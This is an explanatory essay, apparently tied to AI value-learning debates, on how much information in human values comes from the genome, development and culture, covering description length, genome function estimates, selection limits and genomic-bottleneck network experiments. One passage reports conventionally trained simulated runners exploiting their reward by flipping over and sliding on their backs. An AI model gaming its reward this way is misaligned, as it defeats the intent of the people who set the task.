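# How much of human values comes from the genome, from development and from culture

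## What is being counted, and what a bound can show

Human values are the things people want, care about and hold one another to. They include the hunger every infant feels, one man's loyalty to an old friend and a town's rules about who inherits a house. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have long disagreed over how much of this comes from biological inheritance and how much from upbringing and custom. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now frame the question in terms of information, asking how many bits human values contain and where those bits come from.

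Their reason is that anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values has to get some description of those values into the system, and the size of the description affects which methods could work. People could write out and check a short description by hand, but a long one would have to come from data. Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, considers the worry that values are so complex and fragile that a first attempt at copying them would almost surely fail, and asks how big the description is. The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that a machine could learn human values only because evolution forced motivation through a few low-dimensional bottlenecks.

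The information that shapes a person's values comes through three channels. The genome, which holds under a gigabyte, passes from parents to child at conception. Development turns a fertilised egg into a brain, and both chance and the environment affect the result. Culture carries beliefs, norms and practices from one person to another.

### Bits, descriptions and bounds

A bit holds one of two values, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A letter of DNA can be A, C, G or T, so it takes two bits.

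Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something, given what the reader of the description already has. A string of a million zeros has a very small description length, because a one-line computer program can print it. The formal version is called Kolmogorov complexity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) defines it as the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. Most strings can't be shortened like this, because there aren't enough short programs for each string to have its own. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

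The amount of information needed to describe something can depend enormously on what the recipient already has. Dynomight (2025), in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, imagines a friend who keeps sending the same three rabbit photographs, each a megabyte. Once both people have the photographs, one or two bits are enough to pick one out, but someone who has never seen them still needs the megabyte. The same issue came up in the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. One reader noted that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can track good versus evil, and took this as a sign of simplicity. Another replied that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, and that nobody could explain elephants with that one number to an alien who had never heard of them.

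The programming language is also part of what the reader already has. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that switching between two general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, in effect the length of a translator program. That amount hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for one particular object. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, points out that for any given string there is some reader for which its complexity is zero, because a designer can build the string into the reader. A figure in bits therefore means little until someone specifies the reader.

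An upper bound is a number that the true length cannot exceed. If a photograph compresses to a one-megabyte file, its description length is at most one megabyte plus the length of the program that decompresses it. An estimate is a best guess and may be too high or too low. Dynomight, for example, guesses that an editor could cut human DNA by 75 to 98 percent and still get a person with the same looks and abilities, but adds that nobody really knows.

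Upper bounds are easier to defend than lower bounds, because any working description proves an upper bound. No general method can certify that a description is the shortest. Gács describes a procedure that finds shorter and shorter descriptions, whose lengths converge on the true minimum, but there is no stage at which we can tell how far it still has to go. So although a small upper bound is informative, a large one is not evidence that the thing itself is complex.

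People do mistake a sufficient number of samples for a necessary one. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations from which a machine could infer someone's goals. The formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions of value, and roughly 200 times fewer for ten. The post concludes that if learning complex values needs at least 20 billion samples, the attempt is hopeless. But the formula gives a sufficient number, so the calculation can't rule out a method that needs far fewer.

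### Three things called values

Writers on this subject use "values" for at least three things. An innate drive, such as hunger or the desire for company, is a motivation or reaction whose trigger and effect come from genetically wired circuits. A learned value, such as loyalty to a particular friend, is a lasting goal, preference or norm that a person acquires through experience. The norms of a society are the rules and ideals its members hold one another to, and they are spread across laws, scriptures and codes of manners that no single member knows in full.

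A limit on the size of the drives does not limit the size of learned values or norms. Suppose, as a toy case, that the genome wires in only one short rule, which is to grow attached to people who spend time with you and treat you well. Identifying the friend a particular woman is loyal to, among some eight billion people, takes about 33 bits, none of which are in her genome. A ranked list of the hundred people who matter most to her takes about 3,300 bits, all of which come from the life she has led. Identical twins start with nearly the same genome and end up with different friends, so no reading of the genome could identify those friends. Norms can also change without a change in drives. A parliament can rewrite inheritance law in a year while the citizens' drives stay the same.

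A description of human drives need not contain the motivations that grow out of them, even if drives underlie all motivation. Steven Byrnes, in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, holds that evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motivations, while the cortex largely learns from scratch. But the code that trains a neural network is often far shorter than the trained network, because the training data supply the rest. A comment under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* applies this to people, suggesting that the brain's reward functions may be fairly simple while the values a person learns from them are not.

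Another argument is that some values could not be innate drives, even if natural selection would have favored making them innate. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome cannot directly wire in a fear of death, because the concept of death is learned and probably does not form in a predictable place in the brain. If so, even a value that nearly everyone shares may be learned.

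### What the genome bound says

Suppose that four things together fix a person's values, *V*. They are the genome *G*; the environment *E*, which takes in the egg cell, the womb, food, family, language and everything else the person meets; developmental chance *N*, meaning random events in cells and growing tissue that neither genes nor surroundings settle; and the laws of physics *P*. Write C(*V*) for the description length of *V*. Then

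C(*V*) ≤ C(*G*) + C(*E*) + C(*N*) + C(*P*) + a small overhead.

This holds because a reader could work out *V* from the four descriptions, sent one after another with a marker at the end of each to separate them. The reader would run the physics forward from egg to adult, then apply a fixed rule that reads the values off the finished person. The four descriptions and this procedure together are a complete description of *V*, so the shortest description cannot be longer. Gács proves the two general facts behind this argument. First, describing two things together takes at most the sum of their separate descriptions plus a little for the marker, about 60 bits when the first description is a billion bits long. Second, processing a string adds no more information than it takes to describe the process. The overhead also has to cover the rule for reading values off a person. Nobody has written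 such a rule, so it is an assumption that the overhead is small.

Now give the reader *E*, *N* and *P* in advance. Only the genome is left to send, and the inequality shrinks to

C(*V* | *E*, *N*, *P*) ≤ C(*G*) + a small overhead,

where the upright bar means "given". This is all that the size of the genome can establish by itself. It limits what remains to say about a person's values once somebody has handed over a full record of that person's surroundings and luck. Put another way, with surroundings and luck held fixed, a genome of *n* bits can select among at most 2ⁿ outcomes.

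The result is strong for innate drives. Hunger develops in nearly every ordinary human environment, almost regardless of chance, so the reader can assume any typical childhood and doesn't need the record of a particular life. The reader does need that record for loyalty to a particular friend, and it may make up most of the message.

The full sum, however, can be extremely loose. A complete record of *E* includes everything that happens to people, and most of that doesn't affect what they want. The terms also overlap, because evolution fitted the genome to its usual surroundings. A description of one should therefore shorten the description of the other, and adding the two counts the shared part twice.

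It is even riskier to subtract the genome's information content from an estimate of the brain's storage capacity and credit the difference to upbringing. A brain's storage capacity is not the description length of its values, and part of any remainder would come from chance rather than upbringing. If anyone knew C(*V*), subtracting the genome's share would give a minimum for what environment, chance and physics must together supply.

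### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat the genome as the whole description. Dearnaley's careful version of the genome argument imagines a simulation that starts from the human genome and adds what a careless version leaves out: the genomes of enough crop species to feed a society, the table that matches DNA triplets to amino acids, and data on the Earth's climate. Even so, the resulting bound excludes history and social context, which is a large omission. The simulation would produce some human society, with some language and some religion, but the reader would still need the record of actual history to learn what people in the actual world value.

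Chance also matters at the scale of a single brain. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, describes the genome as passing on rules for how neurons connect rather than a list of connections. These rules do not determine the final wiring, because noise in development and gene activity adds variation that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) goes further and rejects both the blueprint and the algorithm as metaphors for the genome.

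In an exchange published by Asimov Press, a reader objects that a machine able to turn a DNA sequence into a human cell would take a great many bits to describe. The reply agrees that the information in an adult comes from everywhere, and divides the sources into the DNA, the physical structure of the egg and sperm, and everything else. In the inequality above, the egg and sperm belong to *E*. Leaving them out makes the genome look more self-sufficient than it is, but the objection does not affect the conditional bound, which takes the egg as given.

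The opposite error is to think that unfolding a short code adds useful design information. People who make it often compare DNA to the seed of a video game. Minecraft builds a vast landscape from a single number, its seed, and the landscape looks far richer than the number. But suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify. A random seed has about a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it, so the player should expect to try about 10³⁰ seeds before one works. Writing down that seed then takes about 100 bits, so the generator has re-encoded the specification without supplying any of it. If seeds were only 64 bits long, most arrangements of that kind would not appear at that spot in any world. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, prove a general relationship of this sort between the number of different things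 a generator can make and the complexity of the most complex one.

Protein folding is very hard to simulate, but like the landscape generator, it does not raise the limit set by the genome's capacity. Random DNA yields random proteins, which fold into shapes that do nothing useful. Where a protein does a specific job, natural selection had to find the DNA for it among a great many alternatives, and a more specific job uses up more of the genome's capacity.

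Learning is different, because a learning brain takes in information from outside. A small genome can build a learner that decades later holds far more useful information than the DNA did. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the extra bits entered through *E*.

### The cost of unpacking

Some useful designs have very short descriptions. The rules of chess plus an instruction to search every line of play to the end fit on a page, and together they describe perfect play. But no computer could finish the search. Description length ignores running time, so a short description may be useless in practice.

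The genome bound has the same weakness. To unpack values from a genome, Dearnaley imagines a computer that can simulate every atom in a human body at a reasonable speed, then enough such simulations for whole societies, then a programme of research on the simulated people. Better approximations would reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but the essay allows that the amount left might still be absurd. If unlimited computing power is allowed, one could also drop the genome and start from the laws of physics, which are shorter. A comment under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes this point and suggests that a few bits would then be enough. That is probably too few, since the description would still have to specify where in the simulated universe to find us. But a method of counting that might find almost no information in human values is of little help to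 an engineer.

Dearnaley therefore asks how long a description must be for a system of about human ability, or slightly above it, to unpack and use it. The essay's rough total of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes is an estimate of that length, and it assumes the system can consult a language model and a copy of the Internet. A commenter on the essay thinks the main question should be how much is left to specify once the system has a snapshot of the Internet. Such a system already has a good part of *E*, and the commenter expects the remainder to be much smaller.

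## How much information the human genome holds

One copy of the human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each letter in a pair determines the other, so there are four possible pairs and each takes two bits. The whole copy therefore takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Nearly every cell has two copies, one from each parent, which brings the raw total to 1.55 gigabytes. The size of the genome is often given as 3 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of a text file that uses a full byte for each letter, although a byte can hold four letters of DNA.

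The second copy of the genome adds only about 5 megabytes to the 775 needed for the first, because a person's two copies differ at only about one base in a thousand. The differences can be stored as a list of about three million entries at some 13 bits each. A person's whole DNA sequence therefore fits in around 780 megabytes. This figure measures capacity, which would be the same for a random string of letters of the same length.

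### How much of the sequence matters

Most of those megabytes probably do very little, but biologists disagree about how to tell which. In 2012 ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a consortium that runs biochemical tests on human DNA, announced that 80 percent of the genome had a biochemical function. Its tests detect activity, such as whether a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, object that this total depends on which experiments a laboratory runs and where it sets its statistical cut-offs. They also doubt that a stretch of DNA is functional just because a cell copies it into RNA.

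A stricter test is whether natural selection has preserved the DNA's sequence. If changing a base harms the people or animals that carry the change, selection tends to remove the change, and the base stays the same for millions of years while other bases drift. DNA preserved in this way is called constrained. By this test, much of the activity in a cell looks incidental. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that Zoonomia, a project that compares mammal genomes, found no conservation at 88 percent of 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins bind to human DNA.

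Rands and colleagues measured constraint through insertions and deletions, where one lineage has gained or lost bases. If selection protected no DNA, the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions would follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes have more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this distribution predicts, and the size of the excess indicates how much DNA selection has protected. Humans and horses share about 111 million constrained bases, while humans and mice, whose genomes have diverged further, share only about 69 million, because lineages gain and lose functional DNA. Half of the constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes turns over in roughly 130 million years, while half of the coding sequence takes more than a billion.

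Extrapolating to the present, Rands and colleagues estimate that 253 million bases in humans are constrained, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a range of 220 to 286 million. They assume that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, and acknowledge that they have no formal justification for this.

In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared the genomes of 240 placental mammals and estimated that selection has constrained at least 332 million bases of the human genome. Ponting gives this as 11.6 percent of the 2.85 billion bases analysed, and warns that the method ignores large-scale variation in mutation rates along the chromosomes. The project could identify only 101 million of the constrained bases individually. For the rest, it could estimate how many bases selection has protected, but not which ones. The 101 million therefore reflects the method's limited resolution and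 is not a lower estimate of how much DNA matters.

A newer estimate comes from differences among living people. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so a surplus of rare variants in some class of DNA suggests that mutations there are harmful. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use this pattern in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* to infer that about 7 to 9 percent of mutations in the noncoding genome are harmful. This total is similar to the earlier one, which is reassuring because the data are so different. Surprisingly, the 5 percent of noncoding sites that are most conserved across primates account for only about 17 percent of the harmful mutations. Roughly four in five of the harmful mutations have only weak effects.

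Comparisons between species also miss recent changes. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, reports that nearly 16,000 ancient genomes show selection on hundreds of genes in West Eurasia over the last 10,000 years. These changes may matter a good deal for health, but they hardly affect the total. Specifying one changed base among 3.1 billion and its new letter takes about 34 bits, so several hundred such changes would fill a few kilobytes.

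| What the count includes | Bases | Megabytes at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 3.1 billion | 775 |
| Biochemically active DNA (ENCODE) | about 2.5 billion | about 620 |
| Constrained DNA (Zoonomia) | at least 332 million | at least 83 |
| Constrained DNA (Rands and colleagues) | 253 million | 63 |
| Noncoding DNA, from the share of harmful mutations (Di and colleagues) | about 235–280 million | about 59–70 |
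| Constrained bases that Zoonomia could pinpoint | 101 million | 25 |

### The failed 25-megabyte ceiling

Another approach is to work out from theory how much meaningful DNA natural selection could sustain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried this in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a blog post that still influences discussion of the subject. He argued that the meaningful DNA of a human must fit into 25 megabytes, and added in the comments that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into the same space. His figure matches the 25 megabytes of pinpointed bases only by coincidence.

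The argument starts from a limit on how much information selection can add per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them breed, selection picks one child in eight, which provides three bits of information. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar result from 1995, that a species whose couples have *N* offspring gains at most log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. Yudkowsky took one bit per generation, shared across the entire gene pool, as typical of mammals.

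Copying errors hit roughly one base in 10⁸ per generation. Selection has to remove the harmful ones as fast as they arise, and this uses up the limited amount of selection available. Yudkowsky relied on a principle called "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills anyone, so it also causes one death on average. Every base that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however much or little it matters. With one bit of selection and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, selection can protect about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

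Yudkowsky checked this calculation with a short simulation in which each couple had four children and the fitter half of the population bred, but the results did not match. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising people not to cite the calculation.

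A wiki page on the forum LessWrong explains the error. Even if each mutation causes one death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who carry the most harmful mutations are the likeliest to die. Suppose that each genome carries *M* harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the number varies between individuals by about √*M*, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √*M*. Meanwhile copying adds *uL* new mutations to each genome, where *u* is the error rate and *L* is the number of bases that matter. The two balance when

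√*M* ≈ *uL*, so that *M* ≈ (*uL*)².

The genome stays mostly intact as long as *M* is well below *L*, which requires *L* to be well below 1/*u*². For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, 1/*u*² is 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times the length of the human genome. If all 3.1 billion bases mattered, each copy would pick up 31 new errors per generation, and the total would level off at about 1,000. Real selection is much less efficient than this, so 10¹⁶ is not a realistic estimate of the limit. But mutation alone does not limit the meaningful part of the genome to 25 megabytes.

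Similar reasoning appears in the dispute over ENCODE. The University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* describes the biologist Dan Graur's calculation of how many children each couple would need in order to offset harmful mutations. At the highest mutation rate he considered, the number is ten orders of magnitude greater than the number of stars in the visible universe. Such calculations depend heavily on assumptions about how harmful mutations combine and which individuals selection removes. The lack of conservation at binding sites is better evidence against ENCODE's 80 percent figure.

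A ceiling like Yudkowsky's does hold for DNA that has to be exactly right. In *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins (2008) imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. Her friend Bob catches one fly and reads its genome, so the number of bits she can send him measures how much information selection can put into a single genome. If every letter of the message must survive intact, the limit is about 0.7/*u* bits, which is 70 million bits at the human error rate.

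Alice can do far better with a very long genome if her breeding makes each position only slightly more likely to hold one letter than another. In a large population that reproduces sexually, the limit rises to about 0.11/*u*². Without sex, it stays close to 1/*u*, multiplied by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the population size. Watkins compares these diffuse messages to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over extra symbols so that it survives damage. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised such codes as a possible loophole, though he doubted that they were relevant to real biology. Watkins leaves open whether evolution tends to produce them.

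### How fast selection can add information

Unlike Yudkowsky's ceiling on how much information selection can maintain, Worden's limit is on how quickly selection can add information. Worden measures the information in traits rather than in DNA. If a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, it gains one bit, however many letters of DNA are involved.

The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher estimate in 1999. In his model, an animal's fitness is the number of good bits in its genome. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the bits, so each generation contains some animals with many more good ones than average. A population can then gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is roughly 10,000 bits per generation instead of one.

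Worden replies that the contributions of different genes do not simply add up in any organism, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are. Worden therefore rejects MacKay's rate and applies the slower one to the brain. Animals with brains go back about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, the design of any animal brain would contain at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain would add only a few percent to the design it shares with other primates.

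This would be a very tight limit, but the argument for it is weak. Worden offers the tenth of a bit only as an illustration and grants that the original proof was not rigorous. The objection to MacKay's model is a good one, but a flaw in a model that predicts fast evolution does not show that evolution must be slow.

### Measuring what selection put there

A more general treatment comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. Imagine running evolution many times over, once with selection and once with only mutation and chance. If both kinds of run lead to the same range of outcomes, selection has added no information. The further apart the outcomes are, the more it has added. For any feature *U* of the result,

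D(*U*) = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)],

where ψ(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, φ(*u*) is its probability without, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Take a site with two possible letters that are equally likely under chance alone. If selection makes one of them certain, the site holds one bit. If selection makes it turn up 90 percent of the time, the site holds about half a bit.

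Hledík and colleagues apply this measure to the state of the whole population (*X*), to the genome of one individual drawn from it (*G*) and to that individual's traits (*Z*), and prove that

D(*X*) ≥ D(*G*) ≥ D(*Z*).

Selection can't specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genome, because the information about the trait has to be in the DNA. It may specify the genome more precisely than the trait, since different genomes can produce the same trait. It can also change how much variety a population contains without changing the typical genome, which is why D(*X*) can be the largest. If *Z* is the wiring behind hunger or fear, selection can't have put more information into that wiring than it has put into the genome.

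The same framework limits how fast selection can add information, and the limit grows with the size of the population. When selection is so strong that only the carriers of one variant breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but the population gains just one bit per unit of selection. Very weak selection can gain up to as many bits per unit as there are individuals in the population. Hledík and colleagues trace the stricter limits of Worden and of the geneticist Motoo Kimura to models that leave out chance. In their example, a population of about 10,000 under modest selection could in principle gain 600 million bits in a million generations, compared with a million bits at one bit per generation. They think it unlikely that this ever happened, but the example shows that Worden's 1.25 megabytes is not a general ceiling.

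One simulation shows that weak selection can store information by spreading it over many sites in the genome. The population has 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites, and selection slightly favors one of two variants at every site. In the long run, the favored variant is present about two-thirds of the time, so each site looks almost random and holds less than a tenth of a bit. Together, the sites hold 88 bits about the trait they influence.

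### Why two bits per constrained base can mislead

In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) call the usual method naive. That method counts the sites under selection and multiplies by two bits. They use it to calculate at least 49 megabytes for humans, assuming that selection preserves at least 7 percent of the genome.

The method can overestimate the information. Three letters of coding DNA have 64 possible combinations but only 21 meanings (20 amino acids and a stop signal), so they specify at most 4.4 bits rather than six. Other DNA may matter only for its length. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026), a study of worms, suggests that some stretches between a gene and its switches can tolerate changes to their letters but not to their length. A spacer of 1,000 bases would then hold about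 ten bits, enough to specify its length, rather than 2,000. Rands and colleagues looked for DNA that resists insertions and deletions, so their total could include such spacers at the full two bits per base.

Interactions between sites can inflate the count much further. Peck and Waxman consider an extreme model in which every site changes the effect of every other. A population that starts from a random genome of five million letters gains about 17 helpful mutations and then stops evolving, because any further single change would be harmful. All five million sites are now under selection, so the usual method gives a count of ten million bits, even though selection has changed only about 17 letters. Real genomes lie between this extreme and complete independence.

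The method can also underestimate the information in the genome, because weakly selected sites outside the constrained regions may together hold a considerable amount, as in the simulation with 1,000 sites. Evidence from humans is consistent with this, since Di and colleagues found that most harmful noncoding mutations are outside the most conserved DNA.

A description of human values also needs information that selection did not put into the genome. Suppose two versions of a brain circuit serve survival equally well, and our ancestors ended up with one of them by luck. Selection contributed nothing to the choice, but a description of human motivation still has to specify which version we have. In Peck and Waxman's extreme model, nearly every letter of the genome is set by chance in this way, and the organism still depends on all of them. Aaronson made a similar point about software in a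 comment on Yudkowsky's post. If most of a program's bits arise at random and a programmer can fix only a few, many more than those few will affect what the program does.

The genome's full 780 megabytes can serve as an upper bound on the description length of human drives, if the egg, the surroundings and a record of chance events are already given. Worden's figure can't be used this way, and nor can any other estimate of selected information. The 60 to 85 megabytes of constrained DNA is a reasonable guess at how much of the sequence matters, but it could be too high or too low.

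### The objection that the genome is not a program

A gene's activity depends on signals from the rest of the cell, other cells and the environment, which is one reason to reject the picture of the genome as a blueprint or a program. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (2026) describes the resulting network as far more complex than a linear string of zeros and ones.

The biology is right, but the conditional bound already takes the egg and the surroundings as given. It therefore holds whether the cell uses its DNA as a program, a recipe or one ingredient among many.

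The objection does weaken some arguments based on the genome's size. Many genes work in several organs and at several stages of life, so any attempt to divide the megabytes between the brain and the liver will count some DNA twice. A small genome also doesn't imply a short list of motives that someone could read off the sequence.

A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, far too few to specify each synapse individually.

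## How development builds a reliable brain from a small genome

A complete list of the brain's synapses would need about 600,000 times the genome's full capacity. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates the list's length from the human brain's approximately 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so naming the targets of all the synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few more bits per synapse. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare the at least 10¹⁵ bits needed to specify the connections with a genome of roughly 10⁹ bits. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

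Some animals have no such bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others would take 302², or about 90,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 such tables, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has about 14 billion times as many synapses.

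A list of the brain's connections can be far longer than the instructions needed to wire it, and repetition and chance could account for much of the difference. The gap between the size of the genome and the length of that list therefore doesn't mean that experience must supply the rest.

### Wiring rules

A short rule can wire up a very large network. Connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid, and the rule is just as short for a billion neurons as for a hundred. In real brains, growing nerve fibres find their destinations using marker molecules on the surfaces of neurons. Many brain regions contain similar columns of cells, so development can reuse one set of instructions. Some patterns in the visual cortex can also self-organise through simple rules for how activity changes connections.

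These rules explain repetitive tissue well, but animals are also born with very specific abilities. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and complexity. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. The genome must therefore be able to influence even the shape of a burrow, and it must do so through rules for building a nervous system.

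The genome often provides a structure that experience fills in. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the places on the map depend on where the rat has been. Zador thinks humans similarly have innate circuits for perceiving faces but learn to recognize particular people.

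### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact set of rules could produce a network that performs a task before it has learned anything. They used two kinds of artificial neural network. The p-network (for "phenotype") performs the task, and its connection strengths, or weights, correspond to synapses. The much smaller g-network (for "genome") generates those weights.

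In the simplest experiment, the p-network had to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. Each unit in the network had a ten-digit binary label, loosely modelled on a neuron's marker molecules. A g-network took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. Running the g-networks on every pair set almost all of the p-network's numbers.

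The p-network started with random weights and trained briefly on 10,000 images. The g-networks then learned to predict the new weights from the labels, but they were too small to do so exactly. Shuvaev and colleagues replaced the p-network's weights with these approximate predictions, trained it again, and repeated the cycle 500 times. This gradually produced weights that worked well and followed a pattern simple enough for the g-networks to capture.

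They then tested the generated p-networks, without further training, on images that neither network had seen. G-networks with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network, produced p-networks that were 94 percent accurate. Random guessing gives 10 percent, and ordinary training of the full network gives 98 percent. With only 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer than the p-network, accuracy was still 79 percent. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the g-networks had captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes.

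The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of things such as cats and airplanes. With 92-fold compression, a network of about 1.4 million weights reached 76 percent accuracy before training, compared with 89 percent for a fully trained one. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training was nearly perfect even at about 3,500-fold compression.

The evidence is mixed on whether compression keeps the most general features of a skill, as Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped. A network generated for digits learned Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better, and the g-networks gave as much of a head start as copying every weight. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. Transferring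 only the last two layers slowed learning.

A test with a simulated running animal is more relevant to motivation. The animal's reward depended on how fast it moved forward, and networks trained in the ordinary way often produced odd solutions, such as flipping the animal over and sliding it on its back. Networks generated by the g-networks made it run normally from the first attempt, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. A bottleneck may therefore discourage behavior that exploits the quirks of one environment. But this experiment used only 4.9-fold compression and a handful of training runs, so it is weak evidence about animals.

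### What the experiments imply about real genomes

The results show that an innate ability can be specified without listing every connection. Given the fixed procedure for unpacking them, the g-networks completely describe a working digit recogniser, except for ten numbers that the researchers left uncompressed. This description is several hundred times smaller than the p-network.

A real genome would have to achieve a much higher ratio. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because giving each of 10¹¹ neurons a unique label takes just 37 binary digits per label. But a g-network just large enough to tell the neurons apart might not hold any useful skill.

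The training loop also differs from evolution. What the p-network learned in one generation directly changed the g-networks for the next, as if parents could write their experience into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, although they expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect. The g-networks' information about digits came from labelled images, whereas a species would have to acquire innate knowledge through differences in survival and reproduction, which may be much slower.

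Finally, a g-network always produces the same weights, while biological development involves chance. Other models don't have this limitation. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only the probabilities that cells of one type connect to cells of another. The resulting networks could perform computations and control movement without learning. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a small artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. However, the random sample included only 65 competent networks. The two groups also differed in how their weights were distributed, so the wiring may not explain the whole advantage.

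A follow-up by Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, studies memory. A reservoir is a network with internal loops. Its connections stay fixed, and only an output layer learns. Hamidi and colleagues built a chain of small reservoirs with identical internal wiring and used a g-network to generate the connections between them. One task was to report whether the last *N* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The chain gained one reservoir with each increase in *N*.

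Training the connections directly adds 6,400 weights for each module of 80 neurons, while the g-network stays almost the same size as the task gets harder. The connections it generated were similar from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained connections in networks that solved the same tasks. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their weights. Training them was less reliable, however, because some g-networks made no progress for a long time, depending on their random starting values. The output layer still had to learn, so the experiment concerns how innate structure can support learning rather than ability at birth.

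### Canalization

Development also has to cope with mutations, injuries and changes in temperature. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term canalization for development's tendency to reach the same outcome despite differences in genes or surroundings. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. After a small push the ball rolls back to the valley floor, but a large push can send it into a different valley.

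Waddington later exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, and some grew wings without one of the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment. After more than a dozen generations, some flies lacked the vein even without the heat. The original flies must have differed in genes that affect the vein, but normal development had kept those differences from showing, an effect biologists call buffering.

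Feedback can also make development reliable. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) give the example of blood vessels in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*. Tissue that needs oxygen sends out chemical signals, and vessels grow in response rather than following a map in the genome. The same rule works in tall and short people, and it still works if a mutation makes an organ larger.

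Development can also rely on conditions that are always present. These include expected experience, which is input that nearly every member of a species receives, such as a caregiver's attention in human infancy. Kaznatcheev and Kording explain that an environmental signal can sometimes replace one that the genome used to provide, so the genome needs less information. They call this developmental compression. The reverse happened in Waddington's flies, where a change that had needed heat began to occur without it.

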